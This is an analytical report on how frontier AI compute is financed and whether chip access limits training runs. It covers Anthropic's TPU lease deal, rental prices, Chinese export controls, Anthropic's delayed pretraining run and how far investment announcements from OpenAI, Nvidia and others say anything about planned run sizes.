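Since 2026, companies have also financed chips without a cloud provider paying for them. The clearest example, described in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), is a deal that gives Anthropic more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Investors lend up to $34.5 billion to the AI XPV Platform, a company set up for the deal. It buys racks of TPUs, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the lease payments to repay the loans with interest. The racks serve as collateral if Anthropic stops paying.

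Anthropic's revenue was growing fast but had not been large for long, so lenders had little history on which to judge the company. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs and benefits when more of them are used, agreed to cover lenders' losses on most of the debt. It would pay up to a reported maximum of $29 billion if Anthropic's payments and the sale of the racks fell short.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
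|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | first | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | first | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | after A1 and A2 | no |

If Anthropic stopped paying while the leasing company owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for $20 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive all of that money. Broadcom would pay them the $10 billion they were still owed, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would owe nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion. Broadcom could also take over the lease and keep the TPUs in use. The leasing company's owner would lose money first, but it has little at stake. According to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's coverage, a unit of the investment firm Apollo put in $0.8 billion and became the owner. That is about 2%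 of the total.

The B lenders receive 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, which on $24 billion would come to $660 million a year. This difference gives an idea of what Broadcom's promise is worth. Epoch AI treats it as an upper bound because the A2 lenders are repaid first, so they would have accepted a somewhat lower rate than the B lenders even without the promise.

The lease is a heavy obligation for Anthropic. Repaying the whole debt over five years at an average interest rate of 6% would require lease payments of about $8 billion a year. The payments may be lower if the lenders expect to recover part of their money from the racks' resale value. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and had passed $47 billion by May 2026.

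Anthropic is getting data centers for the TPUs from Fluidstack, another specialist cloud, which is leasing five sites from companies that borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them. The sites will have 1.43 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York State, Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease with TeraWulf, which has to finish the buildings before the rent begins. Even with Google's promise, the debt for that site pays 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI suggests may reflect the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

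In this deal, the buildings account for about $10.6 billion of debt per gigawatt and the chips for up to $34.5 billion, so a reported financing of $15 billion could cover about 1.4 gigawatts of buildings or less than half a gigawatt of chips. The lenders are releasing the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects about $24 billion, or 70%, to have been paid out by summer 2027. An estimate that assigned the whole gigawatt to a training run in 2026 would include chips that had not yet arrived.

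### Whether financing will limit growth

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centers in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. The loans for chips and buildings total nearly $50 billion, and investors arranged much of this financing before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. If lenders would provide this much when Anthropic was far smaller, they should be willing to lend more now that it has grown.

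Lenders seem to want more such deals. Broadcom (2026) presented the $35 billion transaction as the first on a platform intended to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028 for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. In August 2026, Broadcom was in talks to raise over $60 billion more for chips for Anthropic and others, according to *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026).

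The evidence is strong for deals of about this size and weaker for the full 20 gigawatts. At up to $34.5 billion a gigawatt, the chips alone could require nearly $700 billion of debt. Only 13% of the first loan went ahead without Broadcom's support. If lenders wanted the same protection every time, Broadcom would have to guarantee up to $580 billion, and they would eventually doubt that it could pay. The plan therefore depends on lenders coming to trust the developers themselves. Epoch AI thinks they will as early deals build a payment record, but in August 2026 the oldest of these chip leases was about two months old.

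For the next year or two, Epoch AI's conclusion is convincing, and it fits the group's estimates of building times.

### The dispute over circular spending

When suppliers fund their customers' purchases, sales can look healthier than they are. Suppose a provider invests $4 billion in a developer that has no other income, and the developer spends it all on the provider's cloud. The developer announces $4 billion of funding and the provider reports $4 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the provider takes those sales as a sign of demand, it may build more data centers and invest in the developer again to fill them. A rise in the developer's valuation makes the provider's results look better still. Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because its Anthropic shares had become more valuable on paper.

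The opposing view is that this is ordinary supplier finance. Carmakers also lend money to their customers, and the loans don't mean that demand for the cars is artificial. Anthropic and OpenAI use the computing they receive, and the provider gets shares and keeps the hardware. The provider's cash also lets a developer buy capacity years before its customers' payments could cover the cost.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts are the best available test, and they support parts of both arguments. OpenAI earned $13.07 billion, only about 9% of it from two of its investors, Microsoft and the Japanese company SoftBank. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which was more than Microsoft had invested in total by October 2024. At that rate, Microsoft's own money can't have funded most of the purchases. The demand came from real users, but their payments did not yet cover the full cost,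 so OpenAI could keep buying that much computing only as long as investors were willing to cover the difference.

Leasing deals like Anthropic's are less circular because outside lenders put up the cash, but they leave suppliers more exposed to a general downturn. The provider that planned to resell its partner's hardware could do so if that partner alone failed. But if demand for AI fell everywhere, many chips would come up for sale at once, and Broadcom would lose orders and have to pay out on its guarantee in the same year.

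The main danger in estimating training runs is counting the same money twice. Amazon's first $4 billion investment in Anthropic and Anthropic's $4 billion commitment did not add up to $8 billion of computing. Similarly, the nearly $50 billion in loans that Epoch AI identified help pay for the $50 billion plan Anthropic had already announced. An analyst who added the two would expect about twice as many chips as Anthropic is getting.

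## Evidence on whether access has limited training runs

If a chip shortage has limited training runs, developers would have trained larger models with more chips. Nobody can repeat a past run with extra chips to find out, so the evidence is indirect. Developers have complained of shortages, and rental prices have risen. Chinese developers have worked under US export controls, which allows a rough comparison between companies with more and less access to chips. Anthropic postponed a run in November 2026 for reasons other than a lack of chips.

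### Shortages at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, at first only to subscribers who paid $200 a month. It had planned to include its $20 subscribers at launch, according to TechSpot (2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been growing a lot and was "out of GPUs", the chips Nvidia sells for AI. He expected to add tens of thousands more GPUs the following week and then offer the model to the $20 subscribers (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman*, 2025).

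In early 2025, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 but was short of chips to serve it to users. Altman called it a giant, expensive model, and a larger model needs more chips to serve the same number of people. The shortage doesn't show that the training run itself had been too small.

Two former employees gave Fortune (2025) a different reason for disappointment with the model. They said OpenAI had originally intended it to be GPT-5, but it never showed a big enough improvement across the board. They did not blame a lack of chips, though a larger run might have done better.

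Anthropic had similar trouble a year later. The Information reported that the company's annualized sales more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, and that its products became less reliable because it didn't have enough server capacity. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a newsletter article from Second Thoughts, describes frequent outages that spring. At least three times, Anthropic tried to free up computing capacity and accidentally made Claude Code, its programming tool, perform worse. One of these faults lasted more than a month. The investor Tunguz (2026) wrote in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* that the shortage had also forced OpenAI to cancel products.

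All of these problems affected users, and they fit the finding in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. But a developer can move many of its chips between training and serving, so the outages don't show whether training runs were limited. Anthropic may have protected its training runs and let the service suffer, or it may have taken chips away from training and still had too few to serve users.

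A shortage of chips for serving could also make the next run smaller. In a draft blog post it accidentally made public, Anthropic described its Claude Mythos model as very expensive to serve and said it would have to become "much more efficient before any general release". A developer facing this problem might choose a smaller model next time. The same chips could serve roughly twice as many tokens if the model had half as many active parameters. If the developer kept to the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, it would also halve the training text, and the run would shrink to a quarter of the size. It could keep the run the same size by training the smaller model on twice as much text as the larger one would have needed. Anthropic does not publish the number of parameters in its models, so outsiders can't tell whether it has chosen a smaller one.

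### Rental prices

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against transactions. It also arranges rentals and sells price data, so it has an interest in the market. Other sellers and investors also report increases. Tunguz put the rent for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at $4.08 an hour in April, up 48% in 60 days. Prices without a long contract rose another 9% to 15% for several newer chips between August and December, according to Thunder Compute (2026), which rents out chips.

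For a large developer, the increase in the H100 price is too small to explain much. A fixed budget buys 28% fewer operations at $2.35 an hour than at $1.70. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have been growing 4.8 times a year, so this difference amounts to about two and a half months of growth. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $163 million at the higher price instead of $118 million. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so it could have paid for a run of 10^26 operations even if the true cost were several times higher.

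Small developers had a worse problem, because there was often nothing to rent. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or similar H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September 2026. A laboratory that had raised money but hadn't signed a contract could therefore have had to postpone or shrink a run, although SemiAnalysis does not identify one that did.

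The leading developers mostly rent in a different part of the market, signing four- or five-year contracts for clusters of at least 50 or 100 megawatts (about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to SemiAnalysis). A developer with such a contract doesn't have to look for chips each time it starts a run. The large developers also made the shortage worse for everyone else by renewing their contracts for older chips and renting extra capacity on shorter terms.

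SemiAnalysis attributes much of the rise in rents to inference, especially for AI agents and for generating images and video. Training also contributed, since the H100 can still be the best value for that work and new laboratories had money to spend. There were supply problems too, as memory became so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. The rise in rents is good evidence that chips were scarce, but it had too many causes to show how much computing developers would have added to their training runs if chips had been plentiful.

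### Companies that had chips but fell behind

xAI had enough chips for Grok 4, by Epoch AI's estimate the largest run as of 2025. By the spring of 2026, according to Second Thoughts, it had fallen so far behind that it could not make use of its Colossus 1 data center and was handing it to Anthropic. Second Thoughts also placed Google behind OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, although Google had almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined.

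xAI's experience supports the idea that access to chips allows a larger run. It also shows that the largest run does not guarantee the best model. A developer that trails its competitors may have too few chips, but it may also have weaker methods, worse data or, as at xAI, key staff who keep leaving.

Progress at Anthropic also seems to depend on more than the size of its runs. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

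METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion about training compute.

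Chips may still have mattered through experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress in methods ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Doubling labor alone, including work done by AI, multiplies progress by 1.46, while doubling both labor and compute doubles progress. Tadepalli argues that once AI had made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips. If the added chips are counted separately, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

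The argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, so it is weaker evidence than a record of how the company used its chips. But it shows how scarcity could do harm without reducing the size of a final run. A developer short of chips could cut experiments to protect its next big run, and then train a model of the planned size with worse methods.

### Chinese developers under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese developers come closest to being a test group with limited access. Some of them also publish more about their training than American companies do.

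DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, according to its December 2024 technical report. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. The US government banned sales of it in October 2023. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly eight weeks on that cluster. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, also used H800s for its Kimi K2 model. The parameter formula gives the size of both runs, with Meta's Llama 3.1 for comparison.

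| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |

xAI released Grok 4 in the same month as Kimi K2. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 operations, is about 170 times as large, though it covers the whole of training and the figure for Kimi K2 only pretraining.

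DeepSeek has also blamed a lack of chips directly. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and said it planned to increase pretraining. This is better evidence than the complaints about GPT-4.5 or Claude because it concerns training. But DeepSeek did not say how large a run its chips would have allowed. It used the 2,048 H800s for V3, and may have had other chips that it needed for research or for users.

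Chinese models trail US models by much less than the difference in computing would suggest. Second Thoughts puts the lag at about 8 months, somewhat more than the usual estimate of three to six, because Chinese models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2026 that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If frontier runs grow 4.8 times a year, a factor of 170 is more than three years of growth. Grok 4 was exceptionally large, but even a factor of 17 would be almost two years. Either something is making up for most of the missing computing, or the Chinese developers have used more than they disclosed.

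Efficient methods are part of the explanation. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the operations, largely because its mixture-of-experts design used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. But American developers have also pursued efficiency, and Second Thoughts estimates that they have cut the cost of a given level of capability tenfold a year. If both sides use equally good methods, the side with more chips should still pull ahead. Efficiency therefore better explains how a Chinese developer can match an older or less efficient American model than how one could keep up with the best.

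Chip smuggling would make the controls a weaker test of whether access limits training runs. Second Thoughts says that smuggled chips fill many of China's AI data centers. A developer could also get more chips than its domestic supply allows by renting them in other countries. If developers trained on smuggled or rented chips without disclosing them, the true difference in computing is smaller than the table implies. DeepSeek's published figures for V3 are consistent with one another. At the H100's 16-bit speed, 2.8 million chip-hours and 3.3 × 10^24 operations imply a utilization of about 33%, which is normal. This makes the account of that run plausible, but it is not evidence about other runs.

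Chinese developers may also have saved computing by training smaller models on the outputs of American models, whose developers paid for the large training runs. Second Thoughts argues that Chinese developers depend substantially on American models, either in this way or by concentrating on areas where those models have already succeeded, and that Chinese progress might slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Such dependence would explain why the lag has been short and fairly steady despite a large difference in computing. It would also mean that the controls limit what Chinese developers can do on their own more than the lag suggests.

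To tell these explanations apart, one could look at what happens when American developers make copying harder while access to chips stays the same. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley believes that OpenAI and Anthropic have made copying harder and that Chinese companies are starting to fall behind as a result. RogerDearnaley gives no measurements, and a widening gap could equally come from American companies' faster growth in computing power.

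Chinese developers also have less access to American investors, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of limited chips from that of limited money. Liang's remark suggests that money mattered less at DeepSeek, but DeepSeek is only one company. The disclosed runs are strong evidence that Chinese developers trained frontier-style models with far less compute than the largest American runs used, and DeepSeek's own statements suggest that a shortage of chips is the most likely reason. The runs provide little evidence about how much of the 8-month lag would disappear if the controls ended.

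### Anthropic's delayed run

On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation required better security and alignment than it had at the time. Security here mainly means protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, and alignment means making the model behave as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic would postpone the run further if needed.

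The company had taken a similar step before. In September, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's "temporary pace changes" were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

If Amodei's account is accurate, the starting date depended on a decision that no computing contract would have revealed. An analyst who knew about every chip Anthropic was due to receive could still have expected the run to begin in November. The account does not make clear whether the chips for the run were ready by November. If some of them were not due until January, the delay may have made little difference to Anthropic.

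Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, raised the related doubt that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that if Anthropic were using such a public statement as cover, someone inside the company would probably expose it. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that the announcement was false, but a sincere delay could also have been convenient. Customers were short of capacity and researchers wanted chips for experiments, so Anthropic had other uses for any chips the delay freed.

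The postponed run could still be larger than the one planned for November. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. If its capacity grows at the same rate, it would increase by about 17% during the six-week delay.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the project's forecasters think is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. The forecasters expect a larger effect from Anthropic's experimental rule that it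 will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. If Anthropic followed this rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later.

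## What investment announcements say about planned runs

Developers and their investors announce deals for computing months or years before anyone uses that computing to train a model, and people often take a record sum as a sign of a record run. Getting from the money to one run requires five premises:

1. Someone will actually pay the money.
2. The money will buy computing, as opposed to staff, offices or other companies.
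3. The computing will arrive by a known date.
4. A known share of it will go to training.
5. That share will go into a single run.

Investment announcements usually include a sum, a supplier and a rough date, but they almost never specify how much of the money is for training or how many models that portion will be split among.

Estimating the investment a run would need is safer than inferring a run from an investment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considered a run of 2 × 10^29 operations in 2030, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. It would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents, 5 gigawatts of power and cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Investment below that level would rule out such a run, but investment that reached it wouldn't show that the run will happen.

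### From $5 billion to one run

Suppose a developer commits to spend $5 billion over five years and pays $2 an hour for each H100. If it spends $1 billion every year, it can keep about 57,000 chips busy around the clock. It then puts a third of them, about 19,000, on one run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilization:

19,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 6.6 × 10^25 operations

| Share of the chips used for the run | Chips | Run size | Rent for the run |
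|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,900 | 10^25 | $14 million |
| One third | 19,000 | 6.6 × 10^25 | $91 million |
| 50% | 28,500 | 10^26 | $137 million |

All three runs are compatible with the same announcement, and even the largest uses less than 3% of the $5 billion.

The spending is also unlikely to be even, because data centers take time to build. If payments rise steadily from $200 million in the first year to $1.8 billion in the fifth, a third of the chips would support a run of 1.3 × 10^25 operations in the first year and 1.2 × 10^26 in the last. Smaller shortfalls also compound. If the developer pays 80% of the money, spends 80% of that on computing, and has received 80% of the computing when the run starts, it has only 51% of the chips the announcement implied.

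### What makes an announcement credible

An announcement is better evidence of a real plan if the company has already paid a lot or would lose a lot by backing out. Misjudging a computing commitment can be very costly. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei explained Anthropic's relatively cautious spending plans by saying that even a slight miscalculation could sink the company. If a company in that position signs for a fixed amount of computing, it probably expects to need it, though perhaps to serve customers rather than to train models.

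OpenAI's planned data center in Effingham County, Georgia, is a fairly strong signal in this sense. The Chinese news report *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测* (史, 2026) says that OpenAI has assembled the land and signed a contract with Georgia Power for 3.2 gigawatts, due between 2028 and 2032. Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's computing strategy, would not disclose what it paid to reserve the power, but said the sum was considerable and enough to give the utility confidence to expand.

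Letters of intent and "up to" figures are much weaker evidence than binding commitments. A letter of intent records what the parties hope to agree on, and usually either can walk away. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so an investor that promises up to $100 billion can pay nothing without breaking the promise. The phrase is common in recent deals. Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts. Two months later it agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of chips from AMD, which would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). These figures can serve as upper limits, but securities filings are a better source for the amounts that companies have to pay.

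### Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent

In September 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced a letter of intent with OpenAI to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The company said it "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in stages, as each gigawatt came into use, beginning in the second half of 2026. Siegler, a technology commentator, pointed out the qualifiers "intends" and "up to" at the time.

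Nvidia and OpenAI had hoped to settle the details of their $100 billion deal within weeks. In December, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies still had only a letter of intent (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia also warned that there was "no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements" (quoted in TechRadar, *Nvidia admits the $100bn 'biggest AI infrastructure project in history' OpenAI deal*). By February 2026, Huang was telling reporters that the investment was "never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026). Il Sole 24 Ore, citing the Financial Times, then reported that Nvidia was close to buying $30 billion of OpenAI's shares instead.

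The share purchase is simpler than the original deal, in which Nvidia's payments depended on new infrastructure. ITdaily's *Nvidia won’t invest $100 billion in OpenAI after all* explains that the purchase has no such condition, although OpenAI would still use the money for computing clusters, mostly with Nvidia chips. Outsiders can therefore be more confident that OpenAI will get the money, but they can no longer match each payment to a gigawatt.

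Even the full $100 billion from Nvidia would not have paid for 10 gigawatts. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio has about the same capacity and would cost more than $500 billion, including chips. At that price, $100 billion pays for about 2 gigawatts, so an analyst who assumed it covered the whole deployment would have overstated the funded capacity by a factor of five.

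### The Ohio campus

SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is developing the Ohio campus. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so Nvidia considered guaranteeing $250 billion of the financing. Nvidia's shares fell 5% when the Wall Street Journal reported this in July 2026. In August, Nvidia addressed investors' concerns about its exposure by cutting the proposed guarantee to less than $120 billion, which would initially cover half the project. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the final deal covers a first 4.25 gigawatts and includes a $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy.

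Nvidia's shareholders objected to the guarantee because it could have cost them a great deal. The same risk would have made it a credible signal. But a figure leaked during negotiations can change, and this one fell by more than half in three weeks.

OpenAI later leased the campus, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). A lease is much harder to abandon than a letter of intent. Deutscher puts the campus's capacity at 10 gigawatts and Lilly puts it at 8, possibly because only one figure includes cooling. But the first phase, due in 2028, is only about 0.8 gigawatts, so the campus adds nothing to a run in 2027.

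### Stargate

OpenAI announced the $500 billion Stargate project with SoftBank, the cloud provider Oracle and other partners in January 2025. Six months later, the company created to run it had made no data center deals and had reduced its near-term goal, according to PYMNTS's *Stargate Dials Back Near-Term Goal Amid Disagreement Over Data Center Sites*.

Construction has since partly caught up. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported that all seven US sites were under development in April 2026, with enough time left to finish by 2029. Only the site in Abilene, Texas, was operating. Epoch AI put its capacity at 0.6 gigawatts, twice the figure for the same month on the group's page about AI energy use. Five of the other six sites were projected to be finished at the end of 2028, and the sixth had no projected completion date.

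The usable part of the plan is much smaller than the whole. All seven sites together would have the computing power of about 20 million H100s, roughly the total for all AI chips in the world at the end of 2025. Abilene, the only site due for completion in 2026, would have about 1 million. The Milam County site in Texas had no chips running in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, although Epoch AI projected 2.5 million H100-equivalents there at a cost of $32.5 billion.

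OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 gigawatts to 2.1 and moved the planned capacity to other sites. Microsoft took the adjacent 0.9 gigawatts. The move may make little difference to OpenAI's total compute, but it matters more for the largest run, because such a run is easier to carry out in one place.

Building schedules a few months ahead seem to be quite reliable. SemiAnalysis disputed reports that half of the US data centers planned for 2026 were late. Over six months, its forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, and its forecast for data centers that rent out space changed by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis reviews each site dozens of times a year, so its forecasts are based on much more than announcements.

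### OpenAI's spending target

OpenAI's total spending plan has changed several times in less than a year. Altman said in October 2025 that the company expected to invest $1.4 trillion in AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2033. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) described an increase in July. A presentation that month had a still higher figure, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

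| Date | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.4 trillion | 2025 to 2033 | $156 billion |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | to 2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026 (press reports) | $750 billion | to 2030 | $150 billion |
| July 2026 (presentation) | $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion |

The averages assume that the February target and the $750 billion figure also cover the five years from 2026. On that basis, the apparent 57% cut between October and February was only a 23% cut in the annual average. Even that may partly reflect a difference in what was counted, since the October total covered AI infrastructure in general and the February target covered only computing. Stan gives a similar warning about the rise to $856 billion, because the presentation counted computing and infrastructure together.

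OpenAI has yet to earn or raise much of this money. The presentation was based on OpenAI's revenue growing from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Over those five years, OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in. That was less than the $305 billion it had projected in May, although it planned to spend more on computing than its February target. Stan explains that partners are financing much of the construction, so OpenAI can plan for more computing while using less of its own cash.

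The contracts behind the totals often lack dates as well. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”* (September 2026) that OpenAI has not disclosed a schedule for its $250 billion commitment to Microsoft, and that most of the 6 gigawatts it has ordered from Oracle is still in development. They also cite Huang's estimate that supply could meet only about 70% of demand. OpenAI could therefore raise its target by 40% without getting any more chips the following year.

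### Other reasons to invest in computing

A developer may need the money it raises to serve its users. When Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, it planned to "expand compute to meet growing demand for Claude" and to pay for research and products. In April its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, had also linked the company's largest computing commitment so far to customer growth, according to Quartz (2026). That deal was for about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027.

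Anthropic's annualized revenue grew fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, which makes this explanation believable. If each dollar of revenue took the same amount of computing, Anthropic would have needed five times as many chips to serve its users, even without training a larger model. More efficient models or higher prices would reduce that number, but Anthropic could clearly have used several gigawatts without planning an enormous run.

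Suppliers also invest to gain a customer. AMD's investment in Anthropic came with an order for AMD's chips, and AMD expects Anthropic to start using them in the first half of 2027. AMD also plans to use Claude to improve the software that runs on its chips, which would make the chips easier to sell to others. The memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix took part in Anthropic's $65 billion round. This is good evidence that they expect to sell more memory, but Anthropic needs memory for both training and inference.

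Other investors may want shares in a company whose value is rising. Anthropic's $65 billion round valued the company at $965 billion, and most of the named investors were funds that don't sell chips or cloud services. The round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, so an analyst who had already counted those promises should add only $50 billion.

The wording of a deal rarely shows which reason mattered most. Nvidia wrote that its 10 gigawatts would help OpenAI "train and run" its next models, but didn't say how much would go to each. Anthropic called Amazon its primary "training partner", which suggests that some of its training will run on Amazon's chips but doesn't show how many.

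### Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck

In April 2023, the news site TechCrunch obtained an Anthropic investor presentation that included both a planned run size and a budget, which outsiders rarely see in the same document. According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown*, Anthropic wanted to build a model called "Claude-Next" over the next 18 months for $1 billion. The model would be ten times as powerful as existing ones and would take about 10^25 operations to train. The presentation also mentioned "tens of thousands of GPUs". Anthropic hoped to raise $5 billion over two years.

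The $1 billion budget was far larger than the run required. At $2 an hour for each H100 and 40% utilization, the planned 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million. An analyst who knew only the budget and assumed it would all pay for one run would have predicted 7 × 10^26 operations, about 70 times the planned size.

The figures are more consistent if the budget covered the whole project. For $1 billion, Anthropic could have rented about 38,000 H100s for the full 18 months, which matches the "tens of thousands of GPUs". A final run of 10^25 operations would use 1.4% of that GPU time, or about 4% with older A100s at the same price. The rest could have gone to experiments, failed attempts and other models. Anthropic might also have planned to buy the chips, since 40,000 H100s at $25,000 each cost $1 billion. Either way, the project's total cost would have been little help in estimating the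 size of the run.

Some press coverage was also misleading. A TechCrunch passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* described the planned run's 10^25 operations as several orders of magnitude more than the biggest models had used. Belfield gives an estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month before the article, or twice as many operations as the planned run.

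Anthropic raised more than it had planned. By January 2025, Amazon and Google alone had invested or promised $10.55 billion. Anthropic never released a model called Claude-Next. It did release Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, within the 18 months, and that model was the first from a developer other than OpenAI to overtake GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten*. Anthropic has not published the size of that run, so outsiders can't check whether it was close to 10^25.

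The company's later models are a better test. Kaplan put most of the 2026 Claude models at under 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning. Many took "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Three years after the presentation, Anthropic was spending billions of dollars on computing every quarter, but most of its new models still used less than ten times the compute it had planned when it had raised under $1 billion. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for a few much larger runs, perhaps for the Mythos and Fable models.

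### Amodei's cost forecasts

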